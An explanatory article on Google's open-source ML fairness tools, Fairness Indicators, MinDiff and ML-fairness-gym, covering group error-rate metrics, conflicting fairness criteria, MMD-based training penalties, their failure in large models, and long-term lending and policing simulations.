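# Google's open-source fairness tools: Fairness Indicators, MinDiff and ML-fairness-gym

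## Measuring error rates by group with Fairness Indicators

A machine-learning model can be accurate overall and still make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. For example, many websites use a model called a classifier to label readers' comments as toxic or non-toxic. If the classifier has learned to link words such as "gay" with abuse, it will flag harmless comments that contain them, and the site may hide those comments.

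Perspective API is a comment-scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Soon after its launch, users noticed that "I am a lesbian" got a toxicity score of 0.51 out of 1, while "I am a man" got 0.2, according to a tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning project. In an example from Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a naively trained model gave a score of 0.82 to a sentence announcing a gay and lesbian film festival. Overall accuracy can hide errors like these. In the comment dataset that Google uses for its tutorials, only 8% of comments are toxic, so a classifier that never flags anything is 92% accurate.

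Google released three free fairness tools within about a year. Fairness Indicators, released in beta in late 2019, measures a classifier's error rates for each group (Xu and Doshi, 2019, *Fairness Indicators*). ML-fairness-gym, announced in February 2020, simulates how a decision rule affects a population over time (Srinivasan, 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). MinDiff, announced in November 2020, changes how a model trains in order to narrow a gap between groups (Prost and Beutel, 2020, *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*). A developer would normally start with Fairness Indicators, since it's hard to correct a gap without measuring it.

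### Error rates, and why fairness criteria conflict

A classifier of this kind gives each comment a score, and the developer picks a threshold. Any comment that scores above it counts as a positive and triggers an action, such as removal. To check the results by group, the developer divides the test data into slices, subsets that usually hold one group of people or items about them. Comparing the classifier's decisions with human labels then gives four counts per slice: true positives (TP, toxic and flagged), false positives (FP, harmless but flagged), true negatives (TN, harmless and left alone) and false negatives (FN, toxic but missed). The main error rates follow from these:

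- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags.
- False negative rate (FNR) = FN / (FN + TP), the share of truly toxic comments that it misses.
- True positive rate (TPR) = 1 − FNR, the share of truly toxic comments that it finds.

Equality of opportunity requires one chosen error rate, here usually the FPR or FNR, to be equal across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) also defines a stricter condition, equalized odds, which requires both the TPR and the FPR to match.

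There are other reasonable meanings of fairness, and a classifier usually can't satisfy all of them. One is calibration: of the comments that score 0.7, about 70% should be toxic, in every group. Scores are balanced if truly positive people get the same average score in both groups and so do truly negative people. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that calibrated scores can also be balanced only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same base rate, the share of truly positive cases. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

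A formula from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, makes the conflict easier to see. Write *p* for a group's base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flagged items that are truly positive. Then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Suppose a comment filter has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% for two groups, but 8% of the comments in one group are toxic and 15% in the other. The formula gives FPRs of 1.7% and 3.5%. The developer can equalize the FPRs only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

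Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Critics had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

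Which criterion to relax depends on how the errors affect people. In examples from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), equal FNRs may matter most for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and equal FPRs for a decision to detain someone. Calibration makes a clinical score usable when a doctor reads it against a single threshold.

### Running an evaluation

An evaluation therefore starts with considering who will experience the model's output and how a mistake would affect them, as Google advises in TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* guide. For face detection in a camera app, the FNR matters most, because the product doesn't work for people whose faces it misses, while detecting a face that isn't there is a slight annoyance. For loan applications, the TPR matters because it is the share of qualified applicants whom the model accepts. For a comment filter, the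 FPR is the obvious choice because a false positive silences someone, but a high FNR can also leave abuse online, so Google recommends looking at both.

The next step is to slice the test data by group, which requires a field that records the group for each item. The guide generally recommends slicing by as many potentially affected groups as possible. A model may do well on each racial group as a whole but badly on women within one of them. Developers can check for this by crossing two fields to get intersectional slices, although the TensorFlow team warns that this may take a lot of computation.

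Fairness Indicators computes error rates for every slice at several thresholds, typically 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in Google's tutorials. Comparing thresholds is useful because a large gap at 0.5 may shrink at 0.9, where the classifier flags few comments in any slice. The developer can weigh the smaller gap against the additional toxic comments the classifier misses.

The results appear as bar charts, with one slice as the baseline, normally the whole dataset unless the developer chooses another. The "Diff w. baseline" column gives each slice's percentage difference from the baseline, which for false positives is the FPR ratio (the slice's rate divided by the baseline's) minus one. A slice at 0.2% against a baseline of 0.1% shows +100%, and so does a slice at 40% against a baseline of 20%, so the FPR gap (the difference between the two rates) is worth reading alongside it. The overall rate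 also includes the slice being compared with it. If one group supplies most of the data, its difference from the overall rate will be small even when the model treats a minority much worse, so comparing the two groups directly is more informative.

After checking the confidence intervals, the developer can click on a bar to load examples from that slice into the What-If Tool, a visual interface for inspecting a model's predictions one at a time. The developer can then read a wrongly flagged comment, change a word and run the model again. If removing "women" lowers the score, the word itself is probably contributing to the error.

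### Large datasets, other models and confidence intervals

Fairness Indicators is an add-on to TensorFlow Model Analysis (TFMA), Google's library for evaluating models. When the TensorFlow team introduced it, they wrote that many existing fairness tools didn't work well on large datasets and that Google needed something for "billion-user systems". TFMA uses Apache Beam, which can divide a data-processing job among many machines. This works well for error rates because each machine can count the true and false positives and negatives in its own share of the data. Beam then adds up the counts, and the rates are calculated from the totals.

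The tool can also run inside TensorFlow Extended, Google's system for production pipelines. Xu, Greer and colleagues (2020) gave this as a main aim in *Fairness Indicators Demo*, saying that fairness checks must fit into developers' existing processes to scale.

TFMA can evaluate models built outside TensorFlow. It can work from a file that holds the true label, the model's prediction and the group for each item, without loading the model. For data that fit in memory, it also supports pandas DataFrames, the standard table format in Python. A team could therefore evaluate a commercial service, or a model whose code it can't see, as long as it has stored the predictions.

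TFMA computes confidence intervals by recalculating each metric on altered versions of the data and measuring how much the result varies. It originally used a Poisson bootstrap, which creates 20 resampled datasets in which each example appears a random number of times, once on average. A later version switched the default to the jackknife, which splits the data into parts and recalculates the metric with each part left out in turn. According to the release notes on PyUp, this runs up to ten times faster. In the same release, the developers cut the number of parts from 100 to 20, which makes the intervals rougher but allows TFMA to compute them for smaller slices. The code in TensorFlow's *TFMA Utils* documentation averages the recalculated values, then adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error to get a 95% interval.

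An invented example shows why the intervals matter. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 40 of 1,000 non-toxic comments in group A and 4 of 50 in group B. The FPRs are 4% and 8%, and "Diff w. baseline" with A as the baseline would read +100%. But B's rate is based on only four wrongly flagged comments. Its 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions that works well in small samples, runs from about 3% to 19%. The difference between the groups is about one standard error, so the data neither establish a gap nor rule out a large one, since B's true rate could be more than four times A's. (TFMA's symmetric method would give B roughly 0% to 16%, which leads to the same conclusion.) If the filter had instead flagged 80 of 1,000 comments in group B, the interval would be about 6.5% to 9.8%, entirely above A's interval of 3% to 5.4%.

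The relevant sample size for an error rate is its denominator, which can be much smaller than the slice. In a slice of 1,000 comments of which 8% are toxic, the false positive rate is computed from the 920 non-toxic comments and the false negative rate from only the 80 toxic ones.

### The Jigsaw case study

Google released the tool with a case study on Civil Comments, a dataset of about 2 million public comments from the commenting platform of the same name. Jigsaw had paid people to annotate the comments. Up to ten annotators rated each comment for toxicity, and for a subset of the comments, annotators also marked which identities were mentioned. A comment counts as toxic, or as mentioning women, if at least half of its annotators thought so.

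In *Fairness Exercise 1*, notebook.community's copy of Google's exercise notebook, 32,208 of the 1.08 million training comments are labelled "female" and 26,758 are labelled "male". Of the comments that mention gender, 14.7% are toxic, compared with 7.98% of all comments. Google's developers saw this as a warning before they trained a model, because a model could learn to treat gender terms as a sign of toxicity.

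They then trained a small neural network on the text alone, keeping the identity labels for the evaluation. At a threshold of 0.5 it gave these results:

| Comments | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 27% |
| Mentioning men | 51% | 13% |
| Mentioning women | 47% | 15% |

The classifier wrongly flags about half of the harmless comments that mention men or women. Its false positive rate is 23 percentage points higher for comments that mention men than for all comments, and 19 points higher for those that mention women, or about 1.8 and 1.7 times the overall rate. It also misses a smaller share of the toxic comments in these two groups, which suggests that the model gives higher scores to comments about gender whether or not they are toxic. The developers opened the false positives in the What-If Tool and suggested deleting words such as "women" and "girl" to see whether the scores fell.

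This is a teaching model, and a filter that removes more than a quarter of all harmless comments would be unusable on a real site. The rate is high partly because the developers gave each toxic comment eleven times the weight of a non-toxic one in training, so that the rare class would count about as much as the common one. They switched off the confidence intervals to save time. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain gaps of around 20 points in slices this common, but the 4-point difference between men and women is harder to judge.

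The case study also shows how fairness criteria can conflict. If the test data contain the same shares of toxic comments as the training data, Chouldechova's formula implies that about 18% of the classifier's flags are correct overall, and about 23% for comments that mention men or women. The model therefore does slightly better on comments about gender by positive predictive value, and someone who cared mainly about how far a moderator can trust a flag would have found nothing wrong. Google judged the model by its FPR instead because the harm at issue was the suppression of legitimate discussion of gender, and that choice seems right for a moderation system.

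Having found a gap like this, a developer can look for more data, rebalance the training set or change the training itself with MinDiff.

### How an evaluation goes wrong

Many datasets have no group labels, and users may decline to give demographic details. Google suggests substitutes, such as geography where ethnicity is unknown, or a simple rule that detects identity terms in text. These introduce their own errors. For example, a classifier that guesses age from photographs measures how old people look. Even Civil Comments lacks some identity labels. Google's developers set these to "False", so a comment about women that nobody had checked for identities drops out of the "female" slice. Annotators also didn't have to mark a comment that merely used "she" or a woman's name. The slice therefore leans towards arguments about gender and gendered insults. Because it contains comments *about*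 women, whoever wrote them, it can't show how the filter treats women who comment.

Small slices are a problem even in large datasets. The TensorFlow team notes in its tutorial that only 0.61% of the training comments in Civil Comments deal with homosexuality, and bisexuality is rarer still. The label "other gender" applies to four comments in over a million. TFMA has a setting for minimum slice size, but raising it removes the groups the developer knows least about. Testing many slices can also produce false gaps. With 20 slices and 95% intervals, a developer should expect about one from chance alone.

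Biased human labels are harder to detect, because every error rate is calculated as if those labels were correct. If annotators misread a dialect and label 10 of 100 harmless comments toxic, a classifier that copies them exactly will flag those 10 and pass the other 90. Its measured FPR will be zero, although its real FPR is 10%. Fairness Indicators can't reveal this, even with a larger sample. One partial remedy is a test set with known answers. Dixon, Li and colleagues used a synthetic test set alongside real comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Researchers who construct the sentences can decide in advance which ones are harmless, though such sentences may be simpler than what people write.

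The metric may also be a poor guide because an FPR depends on which harmless items are in the slice as well as on the model. The filter flagged 40 of the 1,000 harmless comments in group A. Adding another 1,000 so bland that the filter passes them all would lower the FPR from 4% to 2%, but the filter would still flag the same 40 comments. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a more worrying example, about risk scores for defendants. Discarding useful information about black defendants could lower their FPR until it matched that of white defendants, but the people detained would then be selected by chance rather than because they were the riskiest. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophy paper, argues against using equal FPRs as a measure of fairness at all. That seems too strong for comment moderation, since wrongful removal is a real harm and the FPR directly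 measures how often it happens to harmless comments. But a developer who sees the FPR gap close should check whether the model has improved for the worse-off group or become less accurate.

Google's guide warns that equal results across groups don't "mean the model is fair", even if the results are equal on every available metric. Google built ML-fairness-gym because a fixed test set doesn't capture how decisions change the people and data that a model later handles. Changes to the training data or another part of the system can also bring back a gap between groups, so Google advises developers to run the evaluation throughout development and again after launch.

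## Reducing a gap during training with MinDiff

Developers who have found a gap in error rates between two groups can use MinDiff to retrain the model and narrow it. MinDiff is a form of regularization, which means adding a penalty to the quantity that a model minimizes in training. The penalty grows as the model's scores for the two groups differ more, so the model learns to classify accurately while scoring both groups alike.

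### Why Google changed the training

A simpler remedy is to leave the model unchanged and set a separate threshold for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed this when they introduced equality of opportunity. If a comment filter has a higher FPR for one group, the developer raises that group's threshold until the rates match. But the system then needs each person's group label for every decision. Prost and Beutel write that this is often impossible at Google, since users choose whether to give their demographic details and some later delete them. MinDiff needs group labels only during training, for a small part of the data.

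Google had also tried adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess people's group from what the classifier produces, and the classifier learns to make those guesses fail. Prost and Beutel found that this ruined the classifier too often. Product teams struggled to improve their models, and new teams became wary of the method. MinDiff has no second model. It only adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

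$$L = L_{\text{primary}} + \lambda \cdot \text{penalty}$$

The primary loss measures how badly the model classifies its training examples. The developer chooses the weight λ, and a higher λ usually gives a smaller gap and lower accuracy.

The penalty applies only to examples where the relevant error can occur. A developer who wants equal FPRs compares the scores of harmless comments in the two groups, and one who wants equal FNRs compares the scores of toxic comments.

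The penalty compares scores rather than FPRs because training makes many small changes to a model, and a small change often moves no comment across the threshold. The FPR then stays the same, so it can't be used to tell which changes would help, whereas the scores shift a little each time. If harmless comments have the same distribution of scores in both groups, the FPRs are equal at every threshold. A site with a single threshold only needs them to be equal there, and matching the whole distribution may reduce accuracy somewhat, but it lets the site move the threshold later without reopening the gap.

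### From correlation to maximum mean discrepancy

Google's first penalty was the absolute correlation between the scores of negative examples and a group label of 0 or 1. Write *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the two groups' mean scores, *q* for the share of these examples in group 1 and *s* for the standard deviation of all their scores. Then

$$|\text{correlation}| = \frac{|m_1 - m_0|\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{s}$$

With a two-valued group label, the correlation is zero whenever the two means are equal, even if the distributions differ in other ways. This penalty therefore guarantees only equal means, although Prost and Beutel describe it as equalizing both the mean and the variance of the scores.

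Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, replaced correlation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the whole distributions. For *m* scores *x* in one group and *n* scores *y* in the other, they compute

$$\text{MMD} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j)$$

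Strictly, this formula gives the square of the MMD. The function *k*, called a kernel, measures how similar two scores are. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the distributions are the same, scores are about as similar across groups as within them, and the terms nearly cancel.

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

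$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{l^2}\right)$$

Here *l* is the kernel length, which sets how close two scores must be to count as similar. With the length of 0.1 that Prost and colleagues used, identical scores have a similarity of 1, scores 0.1 apart have 0.37, and scores 0.2 apart have 0.02.

Suppose the harmless comments in group A score 0.3 and 0.3, and those in group B score 0.1 and 0.5. Both means are 0.3, so the correlation is zero and the first penalty would change nothing. But at a threshold of 0.4, the filter flags none of A's harmless comments and half of B's. The average similarity is 1 within A, 0.5 within B (each score matches itself but not the other) and 0.018 between the groups. The MMD is therefore 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.018, or about 1.46, and training would push the two groups' scores together.

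With a kernel length of 1, the MMD for the same four scores would be only about 0.004, because the kernel would treat all of them as similar. When Prost and colleagues varied the kernel length, accuracy fell sharply at the shortest lengths, which they attributed to the penalty becoming too sensitive to small differences. They got the best results between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the scores, and suggested this as a rule of thumb for other data.

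They compared the penalties on Adult, a dataset of census records for more than 40,000 people. A small neural network predicted whether each person earned over $50,000, and the groups were men and women. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate and had an FPR gap of 0.12. With MMD, the gap fell below 0.01 while accuracy stayed above 83%. The correlation penalty never brought the gap below 0.02, and at that point accuracy was about 65%. About three-quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would have been more accurate than that and had no FPR gap.

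The two penalties did about equally well at low values of λ, so MMD had an advantage only when developers wanted to close most of the gap. Replacing the Gaussian kernel with the Laplace kernel, also a common choice, made little difference.

### Google's religion-terms tutorial

Google released MinDiff with a worked example on the Civil Comments dataset. In *Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness*, Misherghi and Greenspan (2020) first evaluated a toxicity classifier with Fairness Indicators. At a threshold of 0.450, the classifier's false positive rate (FPR) was much higher for comments that mention Jews or Muslims than for those that mention Christians. Misherghi and Greenspan left out some smaller religious groups because the confidence intervals were too wide.

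They then prepared three sets of data:

- the original training set
- harmless comments that mention Jews or Muslims
- harmless comments that mention only Christians

The model learns to classify from the original set, and the other two sets serve only to calculate the penalty. Misherghi and Greenspan say MinDiff has worked well with at least 5,000 examples in each of those two sets. They pooled the two minority groups, which had 9,688 and 3,906 examples, into one set. Pooling makes up for the shortage in the smaller group, but the penalty then compares the combined set with comments about Christians, so it can miss a difference between comments about Jews and comments about Muslims.

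Using MinDiff takes little code. The developer wraps the existing model in a class called MinDiffModel, chooses the MMD penalty and a weight, and trains as usual. Misherghi and Greenspan used a weight of 1.5 and trained for 20 passes through the data. Afterwards they saved the original model without the wrapper, so the system that runs it doesn't need to change.

The FPR gap between the worst-off group and comments about Christians fell from 0.024 to 0.006. Before comparing the models, Misherghi and Greenspan reset the threshold to 0.400, which gave the new model about the same overall FPR as the old one. This was the right approach, because a model that gave every comment a lower score would flag fewer comments at the old threshold and could seem fairer for that reason alone. But they looked only at the FPR, so the new model may have missed more toxic comments. They tuned none of the settings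 and present the example as a demonstration of the workflow.

TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* describes the method as consistently effective for classifiers with two categories and experimental for anything else, including ranking. It also warns that MinDiff won't work well if the developer can't reliably tell which examples belong to the group.

The library's second technique, counterfactual logit pairing, penalizes differences between a model's raw scores for two versions of the same example, such as a comment with and without the word "Muslim". Unlike MinDiff, which addresses differences between groups of examples, it addresses the effect of particular words on those scores.

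### Why MinDiff can fail in large models

The main outside test found that MinDiff did little for large models. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers of different sizes to recognize blond people in CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Only 15% of the people in the photographs are blond, and only 6% of those are men, so without MinDiff the classifiers missed blond men far more often than blond women. The researchers tried to narrow this FNR gap with MinDiff.

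These are averages over ten runs with a MinDiff weight of 1.5. Width measures model size, and models wider than about 11 were over-parameterized, meaning they were large enough to fit the training data perfectly.

| Width | FNR gap without MinDiff | FNR gap with MinDiff | Test error without MinDiff | Test error with MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8% | 37.1% | 4.74% | 5.47% |
| 9 | 44.8% | 42.4% | 5.31% | 5.52% |
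| 19 | 44.0% | 41.3% | 5.36% | 5.45% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 4.99% | 5.40% |

The gap fell by almost 12 percentage points in the smallest of these models. In the largest it fell by one point, which is within the margin of error, while the test error rose by 0.4 points. On the other dataset, Waterbirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds, MinDiff narrowed the gap substantially in small models and had no effect in large ones.

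Veldanda and colleagues attribute this to the penalty losing its influence during training. An over-parameterized model reached zero loss on CelebA's training set after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps. By then it gave every blond man and woman in the training set a score close to 1. The FNR was zero for both groups and their scores matched, so the penalty vanished. The researchers call this an "illusion of fairness" because the model still missed many more blond men than blond women in new photographs.

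The same problem should affect any penalty that depends on errors in the training data. It wouldn't affect a penalty based on demographic parity, which requires a model to label the same share of each group positive. In CelebA, a higher share of women than men are blond, so a model that fits the data perfectly would still violate that requirement and be penalized.

CelebA is a hard test for MinDiff because the training set contains only about 1,500 blond men, fewer than the 5,000 examples Google advises. This shortage may be why a gap of 37 points remained even in the small model. It doesn't explain the difference between the small and large models, because both were trained on the same photographs.

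More recent theory supports the explanation. *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) found that the usual fairness constraints on training fail in large models because the models memorize their training data. The paper proposes overcompensating by requiring a small gap in the opposite direction on the training data, so that the groups come out closer to equal on new data.

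### Early stopping and flooding

Veldanda and colleagues tried to keep the penalty active by preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly. Early stopping ends training when the loss on a separate validation set starts to rise. Flooding sets a minimum, *b*, for the primary loss by replacing it with

$$L'_{\text{primary}} = |L_{\text{primary}} - b| + b$$

When the primary loss falls below *b*, the new expression rises, so training pushes the loss back up. The loss hovers around *b* and never settles at zero.

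To compare the remedies, the researchers gave each group its own threshold after training, chosen so that the FNR gap was at most 10 percentage points, and measured the remaining test error. In the largest CelebA model, the error was 5.76% without MinDiff and 6.07% with MinDiff alone. Adding early stopping to MinDiff reduced it to 4.70%, and adding flooding reduced it to 4.67%. However, separate thresholds require knowing each person's group when the model is in use, which Google designed MinDiff to avoid. Because the figures were measured with separate thresholds, they don't show how large the gap would be with a single threshold.

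The experiment also lacks a control. None of the paper's tables shows early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so some or all of the improvement may come from those remedies rather than MinDiff. There is some indirect evidence that MinDiff contributes. With early stopping, the largest model's error fell from 5.45% to 4.70% as the researchers raised the MinDiff weight from 0.5 to 1.5, which is hard to explain if the penalty had no effect. With flooding, the same increase in weight reduced the error only from 4.80% to 4.67%, which is within the margin of error.

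The best remedy also varied by dataset. Flooding worked best in the large CelebA models but helped little on Waterbirds, where early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) worked better. A developer with a large model would have to try several remedies, and should include a run without MinDiff.

### Later comparisons

Researchers still use MinDiff as a baseline for newer methods, and MMD penalties in general are common. For example, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes one among four widely used fairness methods. Several of the recent comparisons involve language models.

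In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) studied closed language models, which nobody outside the company can retrain with MinDiff. The researchers therefore asked a model how likely a comment was to be toxic and to mention each religion, then used these probabilities as inputs to a small classifier of their own. They trained this classifier with MinDiff or one of two other fairness methods. Across five datasets, the three methods generally gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than no mitigation.

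With open models, they could also train the small classifier on embeddings, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. MinDiff did less well with embeddings. On Civil Comments, Xian and colleagues cite it as a method that was accurate overall but had a poor trade-off when they required a small gap.

A Google study had found nearly the opposite on the same comments. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, built toxicity classifiers from the embeddings of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Without mitigation, the FPR was 2.24 times as high for comments about Muslims as for comments about Christians, and 1.71 times as high for comments about Jews. MinDiff generally gave a better trade-off than correcting the scores afterwards, and both did better than asking for fairness in the prompt. MinDiff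 couldn't be used when the researchers asked PaLM 2 directly whether a comment was toxic, since that involves no training.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain their results. Atwood and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a very simple model, to about 405,000 training comments. Xian and colleagues trained a neural network with 512 hidden units on 20,000. Their network had far more capacity to memorize its data, and Veldanda and colleagues found that MinDiff fails in models with that capacity. Neither study tested this explanation, and they also used different language models.

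Another drawback is training time, because every new value of λ means training the whole model again. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, kept the original model fixed and used MinDiff's penalty to train a small correction that they added to its scores. Like MinDiff, this method needs no group labels once the model is in use. It gave about the same trade-off between fairness and accuracy as ordinary MinDiff, and mapping out that trade-off on the Adult dataset took 11.7 minutes instead of 85.4. Ordinary MinDiff can be too slow to use on much larger systems. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023) reports this problem with one content-policy classifier and proposes faster versions.

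Ţifrea and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few training examples have group labels, the situation Google designed MinDiff for. MinDiff performed much worse on Adult in this test. The model overfitted the penalty on the few labelled examples, and stopping training early enough to prevent this left it worse at the main task. MinDiff was then hardly better than a crude baseline that replaced some of the model's predictions, at random, with the more favourable outcome. The small correction reached a similarly low FPR gap while losing much less accuracy, because the original model had already learned the main task from all the data. A developer with few group labels should probably try the correction first.

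## Simulating long-term effects with ML-fairness-gym

Fairness Indicators and MinDiff both work on previously collected data, which can be misleading when decisions change the people they affect. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a test set made from its records lacks their outcomes. The bank's decisions also affect its future applicants, because borrowers who repay get better credit scores, those who default get worse ones, and either may apply again.

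Srinivasan said Google built ML-fairness-gym because of these two problems. The tool replaces the fixed test set with a simulated population that changes after each decision.

### How a simulation runs

The tool uses the framework of OpenAI Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent makes decisions, and an environment simulates the world that they affect. In the lending simulation, the bank is the agent and each step works like this:

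1. The environment gives the bank an observation: an applicant's credit score and group.
2. The bank takes an action, which is to grant or refuse the loan.
3. If the bank lends, the environment decides at random whether the applicant repays, with better odds for higher scores. It then adjusts the applicant's score.
4. The next applicant arrives, and the bank can use what it has seen so far to revise its rule.

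Metrics then summarize the history, for example by counting each group's loans. According to ML-fairness-gym's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a metric can use facts that are hidden from the agent. It can count the refused applicants who would have repaid, or test what would have happened if the bank had decided differently, neither of which is possible with real lending records.

Google released four environments, which *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes:

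- **Lending:** a bank decides who gets a loan.
- **Attention allocation:** an agent divides limited attention among sites where incidents occur, such as rat infestations.
- **College admissions:** applicants can improve how they look on paper, for instance by taking a preparation course, and this costs some of them more than others.
- **Infectious disease:** an agent distributes vaccines among people in a social network.

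### One round of lending

The lending environment builds on a model from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They asked what a single round of loans does to a group's average credit score. Write ρ(*x*) for the probability that someone with score *x* repays, *c*₊ for the points gained by repaying and *c*₋, a negative number, for the points lost by defaulting. The expected change in a borrower's score is

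$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

The bank's expected profit has the same form, with its gain from a repaid loan and its loss from a default in place of the points. People who are refused keep their scores. The change in the group's average is therefore

$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x* and τ(*x*) is the share of those people who get a loan.

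Suppose a borrower's credit score rises 75 points if they repay a loan and falls 150 if they default, while the bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. On average, the bank makes money on applicants who are more than 83% likely to repay, but borrowers gain points if they are more than 67% likely to repay. A loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying costs the bank half a unit on average and raises the borrower's score by about 19 points. At 60%, the loan costs the bank 1.4 units on average and lowers the score by 15 points.

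A fairness rule that makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group can therefore help up to a point. The group's average improves until the bank reaches applicants with a 67% chance of repaying, and further loans lower it. If the bank lends far enough past that point, the group ends up worse off than under a profit-maximizing bank, and eventually worse off than before any loans.

Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates (TPRs) can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A bank that maximizes profit never lowers the average, as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than borrowers need for their expected score to rise. Requiring equal TPRs can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it maximized profit. This happens when that group already has the higher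 TPR, although a smaller share of its members get loans.

The case for fairness rules is stronger if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay. It then starts by lending too little, which leaves more room for additional loans to help.

### Many rounds of lending

D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) used the gym to extend this analysis to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*. They compared a profit-maximizing bank with one that maximized profit subject to equality of opportunity, meaning equal TPRs for both groups. Group 2 started with lower credit scores on average.

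To equalize the TPRs, the second bank sometimes set a lower threshold for group 2 than the profit-maximizing bank would have. Srinivasan reports that it gave group 2 many more loans over the simulation. But it lent to too many people who couldn't repay, and the credit gap between the groups ended up wider than with the profit-maximizing bank.

Whether group 2 was better off depends on what counts as welfare. Its members had more access to loans but worse credit. The number of loans seems a poor measure of welfare by itself, because loans that end in default also raise it. A credit score is incomplete too, since it doesn't show what the borrower gained from having the money.

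The simulation also showed that a bank can have equal TPRs at every step and unequal TPRs overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining sets of data changes or reverses a pattern found in each of them. Here are some invented figures:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: creditworthy applicants | 100 | 300 |
| Year 1: of these, given loans | 50 (50%) | 150 (50%) |
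| Year 2: creditworthy applicants | 300 | 100 |
| Year 2: of these, given loans | 240 (80%) | 80 (80%) |
| Both years: given loans | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

Group 2 does worse overall because most of its creditworthy applicants applied in the year when the bank was stricter. An auditor who pooled the records would find a TPR gap of 15 percentage points, even though the bank met its target in both years. Both the pooled and yearly gaps are worth checking, especially if the bank's earlier decisions influenced when people applied.

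### Attention and admissions

D'Amour and colleagues also simulated attention allocation and college admissions. They concluded that in these cases too, analyzing fixed data or a single step does not fully show the long-term consequences.

The attention environment draws partly on a model of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Police find more crime where they patrol more, and a system that learns from their records sends them back to the same places. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) explains that this model eventually sends police only to the neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. A test set built from these records could miss the problem, because the records would seem to confirm the predictions.

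Ensign and colleagues proposed deliberately sending some officers to other neighbourhoods. She and colleagues found support for this in their own policing simulation, which they ran with 105 combinations of settings. The share of incidents that police discovered outside the predicted hotspots had by far the largest influence on long-term unfairness, explaining 69% of its variation. The higher this share, the more evenly the system allocated police.

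The problem in admissions is that applicants respond to the rule. Suppose a college admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, and coaching adds 10 points without making anyone better qualified. Applicants who would have scored 60 can get in by paying for coaching. If the college raises the threshold to 80 to stop this, an applicant who would score 75 without coaching can still pay for it and get in, but an equally qualified applicant who can't afford it is rejected.

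### How far to trust the results

Google's developers answer "Yes and no" when asked whether the gym's results apply to the real world. They suggest using the gym alongside real data and field tests to find patterns that might also occur in real systems. In their guide to the gym's environments, they call them "stylized toy examples" and warn that doing well in them isn't enough to certify a system for real use.

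The dynamics a simulation assumes can determine its result. For example, accepting people may help them become better qualified, or it may reduce their motivation to improve. In research covered by VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, a fairness rule helped only when the first effect was stronger.

*Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) studies several institutions that choose from a shared pool of applicants. Admitting more people from an under-represented group can encourage others from that group to apply. But in more complex models of the pool, institutions that don't coordinate can reduce the group's share of applicants.

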